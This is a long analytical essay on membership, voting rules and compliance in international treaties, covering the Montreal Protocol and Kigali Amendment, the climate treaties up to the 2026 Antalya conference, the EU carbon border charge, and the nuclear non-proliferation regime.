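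Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to try for consensus on an adjustment first and lets them vote if that fails. As first adopted, the protocol required two-thirds of the votes, cast by parties with at least half of the group's total consumption. This gave the United States and the European Community a joint veto. In London the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority, so the two-thirds must now include most of the voting developing countries and most of the other voting parties.

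If all 198 parties voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes, which the roughly 150 developing countries could supply by themselves. The double majority stops either developing or rich countries from tightening the other group's limits without its agreement. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but a lone objector bargains differently when it knows the others can outvote it.

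The table gives the date by which each decision required parties to cut their use of the main CFCs.

| Decision | Rich countries | Developing countries with the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half by 1998 | The same cuts ten years later |
| London, 1990 | All by 2000 | All by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | All by 1996 | All by 2010 |

Within five years, a duty to halve CFC use had become a duty to end it, with narrow exceptions for essential uses. Membership grew throughout this period, contrary to the pattern Bearce and colleagues found in the trade regime. Scientific evidence and the substitutes that companies had begun to sell made stricter rules easier to accept. The procedure let governments act on both without waiting for a hundred or more parliaments to approve each change.

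Countries have been slower to ratify amendments. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty. HFCs had replaced many of the older chemicals, and although they do not damage ozone, they are powerful greenhouse gases. By November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*, 176 parties had ratified the amendment and 22 had not, among them Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. The amendment has its own ban on trade with non-parties, but the ban does not begin until 2033, so those 22 have so far faced little penalty for waiting.

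The Kigali Amendment also sets more varied duties than the original treaty did. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their HFC use in 2024, but India and several hot countries have until 2028. This schedule is close to the treatment of reluctant states that Gilligan's model supports. According to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office, almost all parties had met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

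### Results

The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. The Multilateral Fund has spent more than $4 billion since 1991, a small sum for changing an industry in about 150 countries over that time.

Recovery takes much longer than compliance because the gases persist in the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. If current policies continue, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 edition, as summarised in the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to the American agency NOAA's *Scientific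 Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

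The figure of 99.5 per cent leaves out a growing source of emissions. Although every country belongs to the protocol, it exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's account of their results, *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, seven times the assumed rate. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

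Money has also become harder to raise. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the protocol's expert panel had put the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57 per cent of it. The sum is also well below the record $965 million that KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries accepted the HFC limits expecting the fund to pay for the transition, so a lasting shortfall would weaken their reason to comply.

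### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

The parties had agreed to end worldwide production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have been declining. The most likely explanation was new production that no government had reported.

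Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and several admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. Emissions there had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations could not detect emissions from enough of the rest of the world to locate the remainder.

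The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, and those from eastern China had dropped sharply. The violation lasted about six years and probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

The regime was better at correcting the violation than at finding it. Parties report their own production and consumption, and the protocol has no inspectors who could visit a factory uninvited. Scientists found the emissions because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air long enough to measure, and they could trace the emissions because two stations happened to be downwind. China's membership then mattered because its government, unlike that of a state outside the treaty, was legally bound to comply and had a reputation within the regime to protect.

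The parties have been slow to close the gap in monitoring. A similar discrepancy has appeared for HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making another refrigerant. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, noted that the subject was already contentious at the parties' 2025 meeting. A year later, the parties encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Here the regime does show the drawback of broad membership that Underdal's law predicts, since governments that might face awkward findings help decide how much monitoring takes place.

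### Whether ozone was an easy case

Critics of using the protocol as a model for other dangers point out that its economics were unusually favourable. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. CFCs were useful but were a small part of any national economy, and chemists had good prospects of replacing them.

The United States also stood to gain from acting alone. Using estimates from the American environmental regulator, Barrett put the country's cost of carrying out the protocol at $21 billion and its benefit at $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. If no other country had taken part, the benefit would still have been $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost, so the United States had little incentive to free-ride.

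In 1987, companies had no commercial substitutes ready for many uses of CFCs, including refrigeration. They had cut back research on substitutes because nobody would buy a more expensive chemical without a legal reason. In early March 1988, DuPont still maintained that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty helped create a profitable market for substitutes, so it is partly responsible for their later abundance.

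The American figures also explain only why the United States acted. India had less to gain, because ozone loss is slight in the tropics and darker skin is less vulnerable to skin cancer. Its government also had more urgent uses for its money. Strong American action could have encouraged production to move to countries without limits. Favourable economics made the trade ban credible and the fund affordable, but the parties still had to create both before the largest developing countries joined.

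The treaty's handling of methyl bromide supports the critics on one point, because the treaty was much less strict where substitutes were poor, even with the same trade ban and nearly the same members. Farmers used this ozone-depleting gas to kill soil pests, and American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, apart from "critical" uses that the parties approved. The United States, a rich founding member, pressed to relax the restrictions. It obtained exemptions for that year equal to about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, and it kept some for more than a decade.

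## The climate treaties and the move from binding targets to universal pledges

Climate change is harder to control than ozone loss because greenhouse gases come from energy, transport and farming in every country. As with ozone, states are tempted to free-ride on one another's cuts. Governments have concluded three main climate treaties since 1992, all open to practically every state. Only the latest, the Paris Agreement of 2015, expects every member to limit its emissions, and it lets each one decide by how much.

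### The 1992 convention and its missing voting rule

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) opened for signature in June 1992 under the Vienna formula, which admits almost any state. It entered into force in March 1994, as IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* records, and every UN member eventually joined.

The convention gave wealthier states more duties. Its preamble, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, attributes the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries. All parties had to report their emissions and draw up climate programmes, but only the industrialised states named in an annex had to adopt policies to limit emissions. Those states were supposed to aim for their 1990 emissions level by 2000, but this target was not binding.

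The ozone treaty gave developing countries a ten-year concession that depended on how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals they consumed. The climate convention instead listed the developed countries by name, and the list had no expiry date. Singapore, South Korea and Qatar stayed off the list as they grew rich. So did China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006.

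The convention required the parties to adopt their own rules of procedure by consensus. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) includes two rival drafts of the voting rule. Under one, the parties would seek consensus first and decide most matters by a two-thirds majority only as a last resort. The other would require consensus on all substantive matters except financial ones.

Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, blames the deadlock over the voting rule mainly on members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies wanted to be able to block any stronger treaty, and they took advice from American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies. Donors also contributed to the deadlock. The United States and some European governments insisted on consensus for financial decisions because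 recipient countries could have outvoted them. At every annual conference (COP) since 1995, the parties have applied all the draft rules except the one on voting, so they decide by consensus.

The parties have never defined consensus, which gives the chair some discretion. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the German environment minister Angela Merkel overrode OPEC's objections and opened talks on a stronger treaty (The Moscow Times, *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks*, 2013). A later chair overruled Bolivia in 2010, and another ignored Russia's request to speak in 2012. Russia retaliated in 2013 by pressing for a review of decision-making, and the dispute blocked the work of one negotiating body for a whole session.

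### The Kyoto Protocol

The Berlin decision ruled out new duties for developing countries. In July 1997, less than five months before the negotiations were due to end in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any treaty that limited industrialised states' emissions unless developing countries also accepted limits in the same period. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority, so a text that followed the Berlin decision had almost no chance of approval.

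The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set a binding emissions target for each industrialised state, for a combined cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The European Community accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent and Japan 6 per cent, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. American opponents objected chiefly to the exemption of large developing countries such as China and India, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026).

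The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised states responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent, so once it refused to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which accounted for 17.4 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

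Russia's binding target was easy to meet. Its economy had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, and its emissions were already about a third below the 1990 level, which left it with surplus allowances to sell.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. The government estimated that buying enough credits abroad to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and in December 2011 it gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. A state that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent. A state that left avoided this obligation, and the protocol had no trade ban to deter it from leaving.

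The states with targets in the first period produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions in 2010. The 36 that took part throughout all complied, some by paying for cuts elsewhere, yet world emissions grew by roughly 30 per cent between 1990 and 2010. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the share of emissions covered fell to about 15 per cent. The amendment that created the second period needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

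### A small group's text at Copenhagen

Governments had planned to agree at Copenhagen in December 2009 on what would follow Kyoto's first commitment period. When talks among all the parties stalled, the leaders of fewer than 30 states took over the drafting. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then resolved the hardest points among themselves. The resulting text, the Copenhagen Accord, invited both rich and developing countries to choose and list their own targets or actions. Rich countries also set a goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020.

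Most delegations saw the accord only hours before the closing session. Six states openly opposed it there, by Depledge's count, and the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. Bolivia and Venezuela were among those that protested against the secretive drafting. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, objected that the accord would allow too much warming.

The six states delayed the accord's main elements by only a year. More than 100 states associated themselves with the accord, and the 2010 conference in Cancún adopted most of its substance in formal decisions. The Mexican hosts had consulted widely and kept the drafting more open, so the outcome gives some support to the argument that states accept rules more readily when they have helped write them. But the Mexican chair also overruled Bolivia, the only state that still objected, telling the conference that consensus did not mean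 unanimity and that no single delegation had a veto.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement made Copenhagen's system of national pledges part of a treaty. Every party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years with one that goes further. Parties must also report on their progress and, every five years, review their collective performance. Developed countries must still provide finance and are expected to lead. But each government chooses its own target and has no legal obligation under the agreement to meet it. A committee can question a party about its performance but cannot penalise it.

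The terms of the Paris Agreement allowed the United States to join without a Senate vote. President Obama's administration held that the agreement imposed no binding obligations that would require one. Near the end of the Paris conference, American officials noticed a clause saying that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and they had the word changed to "should".

To enter into force, the Paris Agreement needed ratification by 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of world emissions, this time counting those of developing countries. China and the United States, which together accounted for about 38 per cent, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement entered into force two months later. The table compares its terms and speed with those of the earlier treaties.

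| | Convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States expected to limit emissions | Industrialised states on a list | Industrialised states on a list | Every party |
| How limits were set | A shared aim, not binding | A negotiated, binding target for each state | A pledge that each state sets for itself |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | 22 months | 86 months | 11 months |

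The Paris Agreement's quick entry into force had the practical benefit of delaying the United States' withdrawal. A party cannot give notice of withdrawal until it has belonged for three years, and it cannot leave until a year after giving notice. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the presidency, so his administration could not take the United States out until November 2020.

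The pledges fall far short of the agreement's goals, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. A UN Environment Programme report of October 2026, summarised in Down To Earth's *COP31*, already assumes that warming will pass 1.5°C. It calculates that emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to limit peak warming to 1.7°C or 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. If every country kept its pledge, emissions would fall by only 11 to 15 per cent, and the world would warm by about 2.6°C this century. But global emissions have continued to rise.

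### The American withdrawals

The United States left the Paris Agreement the day after the 2020 election and rejoined early in 2021 under President Biden. Trump's second administration gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and the United Nations recorded that the withdrawal would take effect on 27 January 2026. On 27 February 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the 1992 convention. According to the United Nations, that withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, so the country was still formally a party during the November 2026 conference.

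No country had previously announced that it would leave the convention. Leaving may also be harder to reverse, because lawyers disagree about whether a future president would need another Senate vote to rejoin the convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement. Obama joined Paris without a Senate vote, which made entry quick and made it easy for a successor to leave, but Senate approval did not keep the United States in the convention either.

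Other states did not follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that even Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump, stayed in. It cites an estimate from Climate Action Tracker, a research project, that the American exit will add 0.1°C to global warming. The United States used to supply about 22 per cent of the climate convention secretariat's core budget. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the country had often brokered compromises and that its absence might make agreement among the remaining states harder.

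### The November 2026 conference

The 31st conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended two days late on 22 November 2026, without the overall political statement known as a cover decision. The last conference to end without one was Copenhagen. The Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed an "Antalya pact" that did not mention fossil fuels, although the 2023 conference had called for a transition away from them. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable states rejected the pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

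Accounts differ over who was responsible for the collapse of the Antalya pact at COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a coalition of more than 130 parties that refused the text because a smaller group, led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia, had blocked any reference to fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They report that many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance, but that the EU's demand for fossil fuel wording went too far for them. Neither source is neutral, since the first account, including the figure of 130, comes from an EU institution, and the second was published by the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

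Underdal's law predicts that consensus will produce a text weak enough for the least willing state to accept. At Antalya, the weakest text was too weak for others to sign. The EU and its allies could refuse it without losing the stronger wording of 2023, which still stood, and a new statement without that wording might have looked like a retreat. The consensus rule prevented the parties from strengthening their position but also made it harder to weaken.

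Despite the collapse, the parties adopted 46 decisions on other matters, including climate finance and carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They failed to agree on how to measure progress towards tripling the money for adapting to climate change, which African governments had wanted. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a voluntary global target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035.

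Several governments responded by calling for a change to the consensus rule. Panama had asked during the talks for a path to simple majority voting, and the European Commission is preparing proposals. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, complained that changing the rule itself requires consensus.

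The parties can get around that obstacle by amending the convention itself, which takes a three-quarters majority. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this power to add a voting rule. As Depledge explains, each government would then have to ratify the amendment, which could leave some states under the new rule and others under the old one. The proposal never gathered enough support. It is also unclear whether the two-thirds vote drafted in the 1990s would have saved the Antalya text. It would have required about 132 votes if every state voted, so a coalition of just over 130 could easily have blocked the presidency's pact but might have struggled to pass a stronger one.

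### Retreat or the only route

Critics see Paris as a retreat from Kyoto. Governments gave up negotiated limits and the penalty for missing them, and a state that sets its own target may commit to little more than it already planned. As one would expect, the pledges fall short of the agreement's goals. Self-set pledges also leave states with an incentive to free-ride on others' cuts.

Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have left out the states that mattered most. The US Senate would not accept binding limits that spared China, and China and India would not accept binding limits at all. Kyoto's figures support this argument. A 5 per cent cut by states with a quarter of the world's emissions reduces the total by little more than 1 per cent. Modest action by every large emitter could easily achieve more, just as the weak treaty with 20 members in Barrett's model achieves more than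 the strict one with four.

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, credits the Paris Agreement with helping to lower the warming projected for the end of the century from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. Nobody can tell from that drop how much the agreement contributed, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper over the same years, and governments would have installed many of them without a treaty. Paris may have sped this up by giving investors a shared expectation of where policy was heading.

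The American withdrawals weaken the defenders' case, since lenient terms did not keep the largest historical emitter in. But they do not show that stricter terms would have worked better. Kyoto relied on a legal duty alone to keep countries in, and it lost the United States and Canada. No climate treaty has tried the trade penalties that helped the ozone treaty gain members.

### Nordhaus's climate club

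The economist William Nordhaus proposed penalties for states that stay out of a climate agreement in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, which each could impose through a tax or a market in permits. They would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Any state could join by adopting the price, so membership would depend on a state's policy, not its wealth or region.

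He tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joined only if it gained by doing so. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, no effective club survived, because regions did better outside. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to attract all or nearly all of the regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. At high carbon prices, therefore, stricter terms again meant fewer members, as they do in Barrett's model when the penalty for leaving is too small relative to what the treaty requires.

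Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because a charge based only on the carbon emitted in making traded goods would be too small to change most governments' decisions. Such a charge would miss much of a country's pollution, which comes from power stations, vehicles and buildings that serve its own people. He assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and he acknowledged that governments would need to change trade law to permit the tariff. Poor countries that depend on exports might regard such a club as coercion, even though they would be free to join.

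### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union has introduced a narrower measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It began with reporting requirements in October 2023, and since January 2026 importers have incurred a charge on the emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charge is based on the price that European producers pay in the EU's emissions market, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad.

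For example, making a 100-tonne shipment of steel might emit 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the European carbon price is €80 a tonne and the exporter has paid €10 a tonne at home, the importer will owe €70 a tonne, or €14,000 in total, once the charge applies in full in 2034. Until then the importer pays on only part of the emissions, because the EU is still phasing out the free permits it gives its own factories.

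Exporting countries have a reason to price carbon themselves, because doing so reduces the charge and lets them keep revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sells a great deal of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 providing for a national emissions market, and Brazil and India have also been setting up carbon markets. These governments had other motives as well, and the charge is too new for anyone to separate its effect.

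The charge is only a partial test of Nordhaus's idea. It covers a few products rather than all of a country's trade, and a government cannot escape it by ratifying a treaty or cutting emissions in other sectors. A country that exports little steel or cement to Europe is barely affected.

Developing countries object that the charge shifts part of the cost of European climate policy onto poorer producers. They say it contradicts the convention's principle that rich countries should bear the greater burden, and overrides each state's freedom under the Paris Agreement to choose its own policy. They also criticise the EU for imposing it unilaterally and keeping the revenue. Chatterjee and Kung list the charge among the harmful trade measures that many developing countries wanted the Antalya pact to address.

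The EU replies that it treats foreign and domestic producers alike and that the charge is compatible with trade law. European officials argue that without the charge, Europe's carbon price would drive steelmaking and similar industries to countries with weaker rules. The EU also offers technical help to poorer exporters, but it has not exempted them. Equal treatment is a stronger defense against the complaint about protectionism than against the complaint about fairness, because a uniform price does not account for a country's wealth or past emissions.

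Governments can also use trade threats against climate rules. In 2025 the United States threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against governments and negotiators that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, as Carbon Brief reports. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, then failed to reach consensus and delayed the plan.

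## The nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the states that stayed out

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is open to every state and has 191 parties, almost as many as the ozone treaty. Its terms are unequal, because five members may have nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament and the rest have promised never to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined.

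### An open treaty with two classes of member

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, reproduced by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however rich or advanced it later becomes.

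Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, in the form of inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear energy, and the parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. All parties, including the five with nuclear weapons, promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

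The treaty defines the safeguards side of this bargain more precisely than the disarmament side. A state's safeguards agreement must take effect within 18 months after talks on it begin, but the disarmament clause sets no deadline and specifies no first step.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty and presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments then obtained stronger clauses on civil technology and disarmament. They also limited the treaty to an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so governments dissatisfied with the pace of disarmament can no longer threaten to let it lapse.

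The treaty is almost impossible to amend. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board at the time.

### How membership grew

The treaty entered into force in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature. This required ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states. It did not require ratification by France or China, which both stayed out for more than two decades. The treaty had about 140 parties by 1990 and 178 by the spring of 1995.

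South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, after secretly building six nuclear weapons and then dismantling them. Its foreign minister, quoted in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), calls it the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. China joined in March 1992 and France that August. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, agreed to give them up and joined as non-nuclear-weapon states.

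The table shows where the nine states that now have nuclear weapons stand.

| State | First nuclear test | Position in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Founding member, may keep weapons |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Founding member, may keep weapons |
| Britain | 1952 | Founding member, may keep weapons |
| France | 1960 | Joined in 1992, may keep weapons |
| China | 1964 | Joined in 1992, may keep weapons |
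| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

China and France gave up little by joining the treaty, because they kept their arsenals. India would have to give up its arsenal to join, although it exploded its first nuclear device only ten years after China did.

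### Why three states stayed out

India's government objected to the treaty as discriminatory. It also had a security reason to refuse, since China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Pakistan tied its decision to India's. Israel's neighbours had repeatedly gone to war with it. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but historians generally think it had built its first by about 1967.

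India, Israel and Pakistan chose to stay out of the treaty, which has always been open to them. Most other states had no firm plan to build nuclear weapons, so they either joined in return for civil nuclear technology or needed no persuading. That offer was not enough for states that believed their survival might depend on the bomb.

The NPT did little to penalise states that stayed out. The ozone treaty banned trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties, but the NPT lets its members sell nuclear equipment and material to non-members as long as safeguards cover the items sold. A non-member could buy a foreign reactor, accept inspections there, and keep inspectors out of the plants it had built itself, while a member that bought the same reactor had to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites.

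### North Korea's disputed withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, years after the deadline. Inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to examine two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice and did not have to start again.

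The treaty has no provision for suspending a withdrawal notice and resuming it a decade later, and many governments rejected North Korea's claim to have withdrawn this way. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that the IAEA's board declared North Korea in further non-compliance on 12 February 2003 and reported it to the Security Council. It also notes that the treaty's parties had issued no statement on the withdrawal. The parties have still not settled whether North Korea has left, and the usual count of 191 parties includes it.

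The dispute has had little practical effect on North Korea, which tested a bomb in October 2006. But it shows a weakness in the treaty, which lets a state prepare for a weapons programme as a member and then leave at three months' notice. Bremmer and Suleyman's advice that an AI regime should be easy to join and hard to leave addresses this kind of problem.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven exporting countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) met in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. Their arrangement became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus.

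The Nuclear Suppliers Group chooses its members largely by their ability to export nuclear goods and their willingness to control those exports. Because the group is separate from the NPT, it could include France, a major supplier that had not yet joined the treaty. But its rules affect every country that buys nuclear technology, and most of those countries had no part in writing them. Many developing countries have complained that the group restricts trade that the treaty entitles them to.

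In 1992 the group closed the gap in the treaty's trade rules. Its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. As a result, India, which had stayed outside the treaty, could no longer readily buy the foreign reactors and uranium it wanted.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from this condition at the urging of the United States. India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept inspections at the civil ones and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that resisted, but the United States pressed them to give way, and none blocked the decision.

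Critics complained that the exemption rewarded a holdout. India kept its nuclear weapons and still gained the access to civil technology that other states had obtained by renouncing them. Imported uranium could also fuel its power reactors, freeing its own limited supply for bombs. The exemption was hard to reconcile with the treaty parties' 1995 commitment that new supply contracts should require safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear activities. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

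Supporters of the exemption replied that India was not going to disarm, and that inspecting some of its reactors was better than continuing a boycott that left nearly all of them uninspected. By 2014, safeguards covered 14 of its 22 power reactors. No member has left the treaty to seek the same terms, though some critics feared that members would. But the exemption made the penalty for staying out less believable, because the suppliers had waived it for a large market and a useful strategic partner.

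### Seats for capability and for geography

The IAEA has a conference of all its members and a smaller board that makes most of the important decisions. Board members are chosen for both technical capability and geography. According to the IAEA, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the eight regions is not represented among those ten, the board adds the most advanced member from that region. The full conference elects another 22 members by region, for a total of 35.

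The first board, for example, was formed in 1957, when the rule began with five advanced states. The board chose Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, which covered North America and both halves of Europe. Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan took the seats for the five remaining regions. Each region's most capable state therefore had a seat, and no capable state had to win an election to get one.

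*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces this formula to a 1956 meeting of 12 states. India proposed the regional list that became the basis for the final version. India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries could create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Israel remarked that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by such a tortuous method.

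The regional seats at first gave Africa little voice. In 1961 the conference agreed to add elected seats to better represent Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same session it did not elect the African candidate. No African country won a seat the next year either. Ghana and Tunisia attended as observers without a vote, which some board members called second-class membership.

By 1977 Africa had 25 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the seats on its board. In 1999 the agency's General Conference approved an enlargement of the board to 43 seats, which has still not taken effect. Two-thirds of all members must accept it, and that number rises as the agency grows. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it. Acceptances had risen by only one a year since 2017, while the number required had grown by more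 than one a year since 2007, so at those rates the enlargement would never take effect.

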